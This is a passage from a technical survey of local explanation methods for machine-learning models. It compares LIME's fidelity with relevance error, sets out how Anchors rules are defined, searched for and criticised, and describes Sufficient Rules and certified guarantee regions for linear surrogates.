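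Many evaluations publish only that kind of average. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos score each explanation separately and then average the scores over the dataset. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, do the same with R² for LIME's explanations of two neural networks. They say that LIME works well for a network that detects faults in a power system but poorly for one that predicts the energy use of buildings, because the effect of building type is very non-linear. They also say that the energy explanations vary more between runs for instances near the boundaries between building types. The owner of one building can't tell from an average over all the test cases whether hers is one of these instances.

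Papers also use "fidelity" to mean different things. Nanduri and colleagues report a fidelity of 1.00 for SHAP on the fault detector and conclude that the explanations are faithful. But that score only measures whether the SHAP values and the baseline add up to f(x) at the instance. Sarpong and Commey call this kind of check trivial for methods that satisfy it by definition. Shrestha and colleagues use "fidelity" for the average error over copies within a set radius. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which condenses many local explanations into a smaller set, uses it for the average error at the instances themselves, so lower fidelity is better. It separately reports the error on each instance's nearest neighbours, which it calls "instability". Instability is closer to what a loan officer does when she applies one applicant's explanation to the next.

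*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, includes a plot with one point per image. It uses R² to measure local fidelity and describes explanations with an R² near 0 as unreliable. The method of dividing the page into patches had the largest effect on LIME's consistency. The usual patches break text and layout into many irregular pieces, which makes repeated runs more sensitive to which altered copies of the image LIME samples.

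### Inputs with the same score

When the loan surrogate gives several applicants the same score, a reader would naturally expect f to treat them alike. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measure how far this is true and compare the result with ordinary fidelity:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tfrac14 (f(z)-f(x))^2 \,\big|\, g(z)=g(x)\bigr], \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tfrac14 (g(z)-f(z))^2\bigr]$$

The relevance error R is the average departure of f from f(x) over the copies z that the surrogate scores the same as x. The fidelity error F is the surrogate's average error over all the copies. Outputs lie between −1 and 1. A classifier outputs only −1 or 1, so dividing by 4 makes each changed decision count as 1. For a classifier, a relevance error of 0.02 therefore means that f classifies 2% of the copies with the same surrogate score as x differently from x.

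The two errors can be very different, as in the earlier fraud example, where four joint causes together add 1.0 and a free email account adds 0.2. The table gives both errors for four surrogates when each feature stays with probability 0.5, leaving out the division by 4:

| Features in the surrogate | Exact at the instance? | Fidelity error | Relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free email account | No | 0.06 | 0.94 |
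| Free email account | Yes | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Free email account and three joint causes | Yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| All four joint causes | Yes | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The first surrogate looks by far the best on fidelity because its average error is low. It is wrong by only 0.06 on most copies, but by 0.94 on the few that have all four joint causes, including the payment itself. Forcing the surrogate to match the model exactly at that payment raises its fidelity error to 0.50, which makes the problem visible.

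Koriche and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For any surrogate that is exact at the instance and has at most k non-zero weights, counting the constant,

$$R \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \, F$$

Each copy of x keeps each feature with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ), which is 0.5 at σ = 0 and 0.88 at σ = 2. A larger σ therefore makes the neighbourhood tighter, the opposite of what a larger kernel width does in LIME.

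The proof starts with an exact surrogate, which outputs f(x) for the instance and therefore for every copy with the same score. On these copies, the surrogate's error is the distance between f(z) and f(x), which is what the relevance error measures. These copies include every one that matches x on all the listed features, so they make up at least 1/(1 + e^−σ)^k of all copies. If a group makes up at least a fifth of the copies, its average error can be at most five times the average over all copies.

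With k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, about 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. At σ = 0, the bound is useless for the fraud example. For the third surrogate in the table, it guarantees only that the relevance error is below 5.1, but that error can't exceed 1.44 anyway. At σ = 2, the surrogate with all four joint causes has a fidelity error of about 0.05, so its relevance error is at most about 0.10. Its actual relevance error is about 0.005.

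The bound guarantees a low relevance error when the fidelity error is low and the factor is small, but a surrogate with a high fidelity error can also have a low relevance error. In the table, minimising fidelity error among exact surrogates with a constant and four features would select the third, although the fourth is far more relevant. At σ = 2, the third has a fidelity error of 0.11 and the fourth 0.05, so the same search would find the four joint causes.

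The guarantee holds for every individual instance. Koriche and colleagues contrast it with a result by Blanc and colleagues for decision trees, which holds only on average over randomly chosen instances.

One could minimise relevance error directly instead, but this is extremely hard when f is a neural network. There are many possible sets of features, and calculating the error exactly for just one set of five out of 100 may require f's output on all 2⁹⁵ inputs that match x on those five. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard. Roughly, this means that even if the counting were instant, nobody knows a fast way to search through the sets.

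This result covers the worst case of finding the exact best explanation. Estimating the relevance error of a given explanation is much easier, because a sample of matching copies is enough.

### Better fidelity, worse relevance

Koriche and colleagues therefore search for the exact surrogate with the lowest fidelity error. One of their methods, MIP, uses a mixed-integer programming solver, which can prove that it has found the optimum if it finishes in time. The other, iterative hard thresholding, starts with a constant equal to f(x). It adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then replaces them with the closest set that has at most k non-zero weights and keeps the surrogate exact at the instance. Repeating these two steps 5,000 times took about a tenth of a second on a graphics processor. The two methods gave almost the same results.

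The experiments used 16 datasets with between 12 and 1,652 yes/no features, a neural network for each dataset, and ten instances per network. All the methods received the same 5,000 copies for each instance, with k = 5 and σ = 1. The table gives average errors on new copies for six of the datasets, the first four of which are classification tasks:

| Dataset | Fidelity error, MIP | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, MIP | Relevance error, LIME |
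|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult (income) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Seoul Bike Sharing | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had a lower fidelity error than MIP on 14 of the 16 datasets but a higher relevance error on 15, and the two tied on relevance error on the remaining one. LIME's relevance error was typically 1.3 times that of MIP. On Nomao, the network gave a different decision for about 40% of the copies that LIME's surrogate scored the same as the instance, compared with about 23% for MIP.

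LIME's surrogate differed from the network at the instance being explained in all 160 cases. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on one dataset to 0.783 on Nomao, on a scale from −1 to 1. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the gap was greater than 1, more than half the distance between the two classes. Across individual cases, Koriche and colleagues found that LIME's advantage in fidelity grew with this gap (correlation 0.92). MIP had the lower fidelity error in 56 cases, even though LIME could choose surrogates that MIP could not.

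For the exact surrogates, the relevance error was never more than 1.95 times the fidelity error, well within the bound of 4.79. For LIME, which the bound does not cover, the ratio reached 5.22 on the cancer data.

More copies didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of copies, both of their methods had a lower relevance error with 100 than LIME had with 100,000.

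Koriche and colleagues also tested MAPLE, which fits a linear model to the inputs that a random forest groups with x. MAPLE has no limit on the number of weights, and on the cancer data it used about 600 on average. Its output at x did not match the network's in 84% of cases. Its fidelity error was higher than LIME's on the ten datasets with fewer than 70 features and lower on the other six. The researchers did not report its relevance error because its explanations were too long to qualify.

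The results are good evidence that fidelity can rank explanations in the wrong order, but relevance error also has a limitation. Unless some weights happen to cancel exactly, only inputs that match x on every listed feature have the same score as x, so relevance error depends only on which features the explanation lists, not on the size of their weights. For the spam filter, an explanation that lists both "free" and "prize" has a relevance error of zero whether the filter requires both words or either one. Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that their linear explanations can't represent interactions and suggest adding products of features.

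Their averages also cover a wide spread of errors. On COMPAS, LIME's mean relevance error was 0.137, with a standard deviation of 0.239. Errors can't be negative, so a few of the ten defendants must have had errors far above the mean. With so few instances, the comparison on any one dataset is uncertain, although the direction was the same on nearly all the datasets.

### What authors should disclose

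In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use feature weights as explanations:

1. the model and the exact output that the study explains;
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing before display;
3. the baseline or reference inputs;
4. the perturbation distribution, or whatever else defines a missing feature;
5. the sampling design;
6. the mathematical properties that the method does and does not satisfy;
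7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty;
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known failures that could apply.

Items 4, 5 and 7 would give another researcher much of what is missing from LIME's bar chart. But no item requires a study to report the error at the instance or at different distances from it, and a single average can satisfy item 9. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, for a credit-risk model, the faithfulness error is 0.012 under random noise of a stated size. That figure could come from errors that are small everywhere or from a large error in one small part of the region.

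Authors who use the checklist are asked to name the failures that matter in their setting, so a careful author could report uneven accuracy under item 10. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

### What a reader can check

Anyone who can run f on new inputs can measure how the error varies within the neighbourhood, which the average leaves out. The error at the instance is the difference between f's prediction and the linear model's, which is 0.06 in the loan example. A large error there means that the bars do not account for the prediction, whatever the R². An error of zero is less informative, because the linear model can still be wrong elsewhere in the neighbourhood. The lowered line in the x² example is exact at the instance but wrong by 1 at the ends.

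To see how the error changes with distance, a reader can generate new copies with exactly one changed feature, then two, then three, and calculate the typical error in each group. Too few of LIME's own copies are that close to the instance to be used for this. It is also good practice to measure the error on copies that weren't used in the fit, although this matters less with large samples. In Koriche and colleagues' experiments, the average fidelity error on new copies never differed by more than 0.005 from the error on the copies used for fitting.

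In the loan example, a reader can also estimate relevance directly by keeping the credit score, loan amount and debt share within their listed ranges, varying the income and years in the job, and recording f's outputs. If the outputs stay close to 0.74, the three listed features are enough to account for the score. If the outputs vary widely, a loan officer should not expect another applicant in the same three ranges to get a similar score.

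The worst case is harder to establish, because the largest error in a sample shows only that the true maximum is at least that big. If 1,000 new copies contain no error above 0.1, a reader can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such copies have one. This result doesn't cover inputs that the sampling rule rarely produces, and it doesn't guarantee that the error is below 0.1 for any particular applicant.

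All of these checks require access to f. A lender can run them in minutes, but an applicant who receives only the bar chart can't run them.

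## Rules that state when they apply

The conditions of an if-then rule define which inputs it applies to, so an applicant can check whether the explanation of her result also applies to her neighbour without access to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed such rules in the same 2016 workshop paper that criticised LIME's unclear coverage. They replaced the LIME chart for a person predicted to earn under $50,000 with the rule that if a person has no education beyond high school, the model almost always predicts under $50,000, whatever the other features are.

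"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses the term "anchor" for a rule that states when it applies. The anchor for "This movie is not bad" is "if 'not' and 'bad' are present, predict positive". The anchor for "This movie is not very good" is "if 'not' and 'good' are present, predict negative". The first rule doesn't apply to the second sentence, which doesn't contain "bad". If either word in a rule is missing, the rule makes no prediction.

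### Precision and coverage

Write A for a rule, with A(z) = 1 if a perturbed copy z meets all its conditions and 0 otherwise. D is the perturbation distribution, and D(z|A) is the same distribution limited to copies that meet the conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues define

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

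These are the precision and coverage introduced earlier, measured on perturbed copies instead of real inputs. The bold 1 stands for 1 if f gives the copy the same output as the instance, and for 0 otherwise. The best anchor solves

$$\max_A \; \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\bigl(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

With τ = 0.95, up to 5% of the copies that meet the conditions may get a different output. The search can only estimate precision from a sample, so δ = 0.05 allows up to a 5% chance that the true precision is below 0.95.

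Maximising coverage matters because a rule that lists every feature of the instance is always precise but applies to almost nothing else. The Lending Club rules mentioned earlier are much more general. A FICO credit score of up to 649 is enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, a loan of $5,400 to $10,000 is enough for it to predict a good one. An applicant with a score of 672 who wants $8,000 can see that the second rule applies to her. On numerical columns, a rule like this marks out a box, and *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that it is easy to check whether an input is inside.

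### How the search works

With 20 features there are about a million possible rules, so the 2018 algorithm builds them up gradually:

1. It starts with the empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to every copy.
2. It creates candidates by adding one condition that is true of the instance to each rule it has kept.
3. It draws copies that meet each candidate's conditions, runs f on them and estimates the candidate's precision.
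4. It keeps the ten most precise candidates, which form the "beam", and returns to step 2.
5. Whenever a candidate's precision is above 0.95 with enough confidence, it compares the candidate's coverage with that of the best anchor so far and keeps the wider one. Adding conditions can only reduce coverage, so it drops any candidate that already covers less than the best anchor. When no candidates remain, it returns the best anchor.

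Step 3 takes the most computation, because every copy requires a run of f. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and each pull tests one copy. They use KL-LUCB, which keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. To find the single best candidate, it repeatedly samples from the current leader and from the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than ε = 0.1 above the leader's lower bound. It therefore uses few samples on clearly bad candidates and most of them on candidates that are hard to tell apart.

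Even a perfect rule needs at least 59 copies to qualify, because a rule with a true precision of 0.95 would still produce 58 matching copies in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues generated their explanations in a few seconds to a few minutes, but did not test how sensitive the results are to the settings.

The earlier fraud example shows how the search finds a combination. Suppose the model flags any payment that scores above 0.5, which happens only if all four joint causes are present. Each feature stays with probability 0.5.

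| Joint causes in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 100% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 6% |

Adding the free email account never raises precision, so the final rule lists only the four joint causes. LIME limited to one feature would have shown just the email account.

In the first round, a joint cause has a precision of 12.5% and the email account 6%, a difference smaller than the tolerance of 0.1. A search that kept only one rule could therefore start with the email account and never remove it. A beam of ten avoids this because, with five features, it keeps every first-round candidate. The 2016 version kept only one rule, and it looked for the shortest precise rule instead of the one with the widest coverage.

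A beam search that keeps ten candidates can still miss features that act only in combination. In the example with mismatched billing and delivery countries, a condition on either country alone leaves precision at 50%, the same as the empty rule. With 20 features, all the first-round candidates therefore tie. If the search keeps ten of them at random, they include at least one of the two countries about 76% of the time, and the next round finds the pair. In the remaining cases, every later rule contains at least one irrelevant condition.

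### One sufficient combination

For the spam filter with "free" and "prize", anchors separate some of the rules that LIME's weights could not. Each word again stays with probability 0.5:

| Filter's rule | Anchor for an email with both words | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | "free" and "prize" → 1 | 0.25 |
| Either suffices (OR) | "free" → 1, or "prize" → 1 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one (XOR) | "free" and "prize" → 0 | 0.25 |
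| Both or neither | "free" and "prize" → 1 | 0.25 |

For the AND filter, a rule with only "free" has a precision of 0.5, so the anchor must include both words. For the OR filter, one word is enough. The anchors therefore differ, although LIME gave both filters the same two bars.

But an anchor shows one sufficient combination, not the whole interaction. If a model predicts spam when an email contains "free" or "prize", the two possible anchors have the same precision and coverage, so the search returns one of them arbitrarily. The rule "if 'free' is present, predict spam" doesn't show that "prize" is also sufficient. Similarly, an applicant rejected for two reasons, each sufficient alone, would see only one of them and could fix that problem only to be rejected again for the other.

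An anchor also gives no information about inputs that don't meet its conditions. AND and the last filter in the table have the same anchor, but for an email with neither word, AND outputs 0 and the last filter outputs 1. Someone who infers from the anchor that an email without these words isn't spam will be right about AND but wrong about the last filter.

### Borderline cases and missing effect sizes

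Anchors work badly when the prediction is close to the decision boundary. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, an income model gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and almost any change to his features would reverse the prediction. His anchor sets conditions on nine of the twelve features: American, low capital loss, white, a husband, married, aged 28 to 37, male, a high-school graduate and in a blue-collar job. The rule correctly shows that the prediction is fragile, but it applies to few other people and doesn't show which features raise or lower the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a linear LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases, although readers may still apply it too widely.

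Even a short anchor has no effect sizes. If the lender's model approves an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.74, the anchor explains the decision to approve, not the probability. It doesn't show whether the credit score matters more than the loan amount, or how far the probability would fall if she borrowed more. Sarpong and Commey treat anchors as a boundary case in their survey because a rule has no number for each feature. The method also needs outputs that can match exactly, so a model that predicts a price or a risk score first needs a cut-off to turn its output into classes.

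Two anchors can also conflict. One rule might cover 30% of applicants and predict approval, while another covers 20% and predicts rejection. The model's decision for anyone who meets both must contradict at least one of the rules. If each rule is wrong for at most 5% of the applicants it covers, the overlap is at most 1.5% + 1%, or 2.5% of all applicants. Conflicts should therefore be rare when both rules reach their target precision on the same population, but the rules don't determine which prediction matches the model's decision for an applicant in the overlap. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user, investigating further and perhaps raising τ.

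However, *ReasonX* (2026), which introduces a competing method, ran Anchors on 100 test instances per setting and found that raising τ, the required precision, made the rules longer and reduced their coverage.

### Precise on which inputs?

The 95% figure holds for copies drawn from D, but readers will apply the rule to real inputs. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values named in the rule and take the rest of the row from a single real record. This preserves the correlations among the other columns, which LIME's sampling breaks.

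For text, the method in the 2018 paper swaps in similar words. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the released software by default instead replaces each word outside the rule with the token "UNK", independently and with probability one half. The software also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage. On these copies the two aims are the same, because a rule with s different words, each occurring once, always covers 1/2^s of them. But this coverage does not measure how many real texts contain the words. A rule with "free" and "prize" covers 25% of the copies, even if only one real email in a thousand contains both.

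A word can disappear from the rule because the text repeats it. Lopardo and colleagues tested a model that calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" appears four times, an altered copy of the review loses all four occurrences with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, so a rule with only "good" falls short of the required 95% precision. If it appears five times, the probability is 1/32, about 3%, and "good" alone qualifies. Running the software 100 times confirmed that "very" mostly drops out at five occurrences. The resulting rule, "if 'good' is present, predict positive", is about 97% precise on the altered copies but wrong for every real review that contains "good" without "very". This failure is serious because the method's main advantage is stating clearly where a rule applies.

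Rules tend to be long for borderline predictions. When a model is very confident, however, many short rules qualify, and the software picks among them more or less at random. For a logistic model, which is linear, the theory predicts that the anchor will contain the words with the largest positive weights, after adjusting for how common each word is. On Yelp reviews, the average overlap between the anchor and those words was only 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.80 for reviews where the model's confidence was below 75%.

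For images, the 2018 method keeps the patches named in the rule and covers the rest with another picture. This showed that Inception could recognise a beagle without legs, or under water. But no other photograph contains exactly the same patches, so the rule applies only to altered versions of one picture. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations can't be compared across images.

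Several researchers have tested anchors against a stricter standard, based on the 2018 paper's statement that changes to the other features "do not matter". *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used a logical solver to search for inputs that meet an anchor's conditions but get a different prediction. The models were boosted trees, which a solver can analyse exactly. It found such counterexamples for 80.5% of anchors on the Adult income data, 84.4% on COMPAS, 99.4% on a second recidivism dataset and 99.7% on German credit, but only 3.0% on the lending data. The feature sets LIME selected did slightly better on every dataset except lending. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) uses results of this kind to argue that model-agnostic explanations can't be trusted.

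These figures are consistent with the guarantee, because anchors allow exceptions in up to 5% of cases. The solver has to find only one exception, which may be a combination of values that no real person has. Still, the figures show that a reader should take the rule to mean "nearly always, on inputs like the copies".

*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) made a fairer comparison by measuring precision as a probability. It used decision trees, for which the conditions that lead to a prediction are known. With τ at 0.95, Anchors failed to give precise and short explanations under either a uniform distribution or one based on the data. On one dataset, an average of less than 20% of the features in an anchor were ones the tree had used for that prediction. The comparison was meant to support the paper's own method, which uses the tree's structure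 and so can't explain a black box.

### Sufficient Rules

An anchor's precision is an average over the region where the rule applies, so it can hide uneven accuracy, just as LIME's fidelity can. Suppose the rule is "if the credit score is between 650 and 850, predict approval", scores are spread evenly over that range, and the model rejects everyone below 658 and approves everyone else. The rule's precision is 96%, but it is wrong for every applicant between 650 and 658.

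Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, proposed a stricter definition. Let S be the set of features in the rule, L the box of values that the rule allows for them, and π the required probability. The two conditions are

$$\text{Anchor: } P\bigl(f(X)=f(x) \mid X_S \in L\bigr) \ge \pi$$

$$\text{Sufficient Rule: } P\bigl(f(X)=f(x) \mid X_S = z_S\bigr) \ge \pi \ \text{ for every } z_S \in L$$

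A Sufficient Rule must hold separately at each credit score it allows, so in this example the box would have to start at 658. But the probability is still an average over the features outside the rule. If the model rejects the 4% of applicants with the largest debts, regardless of credit score, a Sufficient Rule that mentions only the credit score can be wrong for all of them.

The method estimates these probabilities with a random forest and uses the forest's split points, so the user doesn't have to cut the columns into ranges first. It also handles numerical outputs, by requiring f to stay close to its original value rather than equal it. The probabilities are defined over the distribution of the real data instead of a separate perturbation distribution.

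Amoukou and Brunel also list all the sufficient sets of features and score each feature by how often it appears. For the spam filter, AND has one smallest sufficient set, containing both words, so each word scores 1. OR has two, each containing one word, so each word scores 0.5. The lower scores for OR show that either word is enough, whereas a single anchor would list only one of them.

Amoukou and Brunel compared Anchors with Sufficient Rules on artificial data for which the relevant features were known. Two features placed the points on two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They then added 100 noise features, the first of which reversed the classes whenever it was positive. Across 1,000 instances, the rules from Anchors had an average of 10 conditions, while those from Sufficient Rules had 2. Of the features in the Anchors rules, 48% were irrelevant, compared with 3% for Sufficient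 Rules. For two almost identical points, Anchors produced rules with five conditions each, but only two of the conditions involved the same features. They also report that Anchors was very sensitive to the random seed.

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced Sufficient Rules, and its setup favored that method. The model being explained was a random forest, which is also what Sufficient Rules uses for its estimates. The method also begins by narrowing its search to the ten features the forest uses most, which is a large advantage when 99 of 102 features are irrelevant.

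The differences were much smaller on real data:

| Dataset | Average length, Anchors | Average length, Sufficient Rules | Longest rule, Anchors | Longest rule, Sufficient Rules | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, Sufficient Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.83 | 1.60 | 11 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| NHANES I (health) | 1.80 | 1.30 | 16 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Employee attrition | 0.82 | 1.15 | 21 | 9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

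The rules also predicted a similar share of unseen cases correctly, between 0.92 and 0.97 for both methods. An average length below 1 means some anchors had no conditions. This happens when at least 95% of the copies get the same prediction anyway. Such a rule is accurate but explains nothing about the individual employee.

However, Anchors was still unstable on real data. When Amoukou and Brunel ran it repeatedly on the same COMPAS defendants without changing anything, it gave an average of seven different rules per person. Each rule may be valid, but a defendant who receives one should know that the others exist.

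### Better and faster searches

Some of these faults come from the search, not from the idea of an anchor. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) uses a solver to find the best rule of a given length for a sample of copies, instead of adding conditions one at a time. On 20 of 25 benchmarks, its rules were wrong for less than 20% of the inputs they covered, and they were more precise than anchors in the comparisons by rule length. *ReasonX* takes its rules from a decision tree fitted to the model. These rules were more precise than anchors and had wider coverage, and ReasonX ran 10 to 100 times faster, but anchors were shorter on average. ReasonX also returns no rule when its tree's confidence is too low, while Anchors always returns one.

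Speed has become a bigger problem as models have grown. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 513 seconds to find an anchor for one film-review prediction by Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The paper's method, also called MAnchors, stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 80% while it explains one input. For a similar new input, it replaces each feature in the stored rule with the closest one in the new input, so "best" might become "nice". It then adds conditions to the rule until its precision reaches 95%.

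This cut the average time for Llama to 59 seconds and the number of model runs by 87%. For smaller models, including random forests and an image classifier, MAnchors was about 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the original.

The rules became slightly worse. For Llama, their average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues call the quality relatively stable, but they chose settings that kept the average change below 25% for length and 10% for coverage. With another language model, Gemma 2 2B, coverage on one set of film reviews fell from 0.17 to 0.13.

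They also set δ to 0.6, which they describe as the Anchors default, although the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under the formal definition, a δ of 0.6 requires only a 40% probability that the rule reaches 95% precision, so anyone relying on the guarantee needs to check this setting.

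## Linear explanations with a certified region

An anchor defines the region where it applies but gives no feature weights. The alternative is to keep the linear surrogate and specify a region where tests or a proof show that the surrogate matches f.

### What a bare explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a theoretical reason for wanting such a region. They ask how far an explanation narrows down what f could be. The recipient starts with a set F of candidate functions, such as all decision trees or all differentiable functions. The prediction f(x) leaves only the candidates with the same output at x. The explanation leaves only those that would also get the same explanation:

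$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{h \in \mathcal{F} : h(x)=f(x)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{h \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(h,x)=E(f,x)\}$$

Here E(h, x) is the explanation of h's prediction for x. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first, not just smaller. Complexity here is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a set can match random labels. Each draw consists of n random inputs, each labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the complexity is the average match achieved by the best function for each draw. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels scores 1 and a set with a single function scores 0.

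An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules out no further possibilities for f. By contrast, if the recipient knows that f is linear, the prediction and the gradient at x determine f completely.

The gradient is not informative for differentiable functions in general. We can bend the function that best matches the random labels in a tiny area around x until its slope at x equals f's. The area is too small to contain any of the random inputs, so the function still matches the labels just as well.

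SHAP uses inputs far from x, but it fails in a similar way for decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values at x depend only on f's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. A deep tree can match all the random labels using tiny boxes that avoid those points. Anchors with a precision below 100% also fail for such trees, because the exceptions fit into boxes too small to affect the precision.

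Explanations become informative again if the recipient knows that f is simple. For SHAP and anchors, a limit on the depth of the tree is enough. For gradients, the slope must be bounded and change slowly. Suppose the slope at x is +0.001 per point of credit score and changes by at most 0.00001 with each further point. For an applicant 20 points higher, the slope predicts a change in f of +0.02, with an error of at most 0.002. At 100 points, it predicts +0.10, with an error of at most 0.05. At 200 points, the possible error is as large as the predicted change of 0.20.

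A developer who can't promise that f is simple can instead specify the region where the explanation holds. An explanation that comes with a radius, and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius, is informative for any differentiable function with bounded slopes. Günther and colleagues infer that local explanations in their current form could hardly satisfy the right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

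Under this strict definition, an anchor with 99.9% precision is uninformative about deep trees, because for any labels on the sampled inputs, some deep tree matches them and still gives the anchor that precision. But the lender chooses f before seeing the next applicant. If the applicant resembles the copies and meets the rule's conditions, the rule is 99.9% likely to be right about her.

The results for gradients also don't transfer directly to LIME. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient, but LIME's default neighbourhood for tabular data covers nearly the whole range of the data. However, the result for SHAP shows that using distant inputs doesn't guarantee an informative explanation.

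### Boxes tested by sampling

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, take a finished surrogate and add a box that has a lower and an upper limit for every feature. They call the surrogate faithful at a point if it differs from f by less than a tolerance ε that the user sets. The box's purity is the share of its volume in which the surrogate is faithful. They aim to find the largest box around x with a purity of at least 99%, accepting a 1% chance that the true purity is lower.

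Finding the largest box is impractical with many features. In the worst case, the number of model runs grows with the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. The method therefore looks for a large box instead of the largest:

1. It finds an interval for each feature separately, holding the other features at the instance's values.
2. It merges these intervals into boxes for larger and larger groups of features, adding one feature at a time. A merged box has to stay within the limits of the smaller boxes, which keeps the search manageable.
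3. At each merge, it draws random points and checks the surrogate at each one. It looks for the box that contains the most faithful points and no unfaithful ones. It then moves the sides outward until they reach an unfaithful point or the edge of the search area.
4. It draws new random points from this box. If the surrogate is faithful at all of them, it accepts the box. If not, it adds the failures to its list and returns to step 3.

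The guarantee comes from step 4. Suppose the surrogate fails in more than 1% of the box. Then each random point has less than a 99% chance of passing, and the chance that 299 points all pass is below 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. With no failure in 299 samples, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. In general, the number of samples needed is

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log \rho} \right\rceil$$

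where ρ is the required purity and δ is the accepted chance of error. For 99% confidence, M is 459. But the search tests many boxes, and each test is another chance for a bad box to pass by luck. The method compensates by making each test stricter than the last. By the hundredth test, a box has to pass about 1,340 samples in a row.

Havasi and colleagues compared their boxes with two simpler regions: a ball around the instance, and a box that grows step by step for as long as it passes the test. They used artificial data with five clusters of points and measured how much of the instance's own cluster each region contained. These are the averages for a linear surrogate of a random forest:

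| Region | Share of the cluster, 2 features | Share of the cluster, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Box grown step by step | 66.5% | 13.6% |
| Box built by merging | 82.0% | 53.1% |

When the black-box model was a neural network, the last row fell to 79.0% and 31.7%.

Coverage falls with more features because an input has to be inside every interval. If 10 features are independent and evenly spread, a box that keeps half the range of each covers 0.5¹⁰ of the inputs, or about 0.1%. To cover half of the inputs, it would have to keep about 93% of every range. Real features are often correlated, which raises coverage. For example, an applicant who is inside the income interval is more likely to be inside the loan interval too.

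Computing the boxes also takes many model runs. On breast-cancer data with 30 features, the method needed an average of 245,000 runs per box, about 49 times as many as LIME uses by default. Each box has 30 intervals, although an explanation could leave out the ones that span the whole range of the data.

These intervals can reveal when a sparse explanation wrongly leaves out a feature. In one experiment, Havasi and colleagues gave an important feature a weight of zero in the surrogate. They then computed boxes for the real model and for a version that did not use the feature. On all five datasets, the real model's box was much narrower along that feature. They chose instances where the omission made a large difference, so subtler omissions may be harder to see. Still, a loan officer who saw a narrow limit on a feature with no bar would have a warning that the bar chart is incomplete.

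The guarantee also depends on how faithfulness is defined. In the comparisons of box size, the surrogate passed if it predicted the same class as f, or if its confidence was within 10 percentage points of f's. A surrogate that gave an applicant a 55% chance of repayment would pass even if f gave her 95%.

### Searching for the worst point

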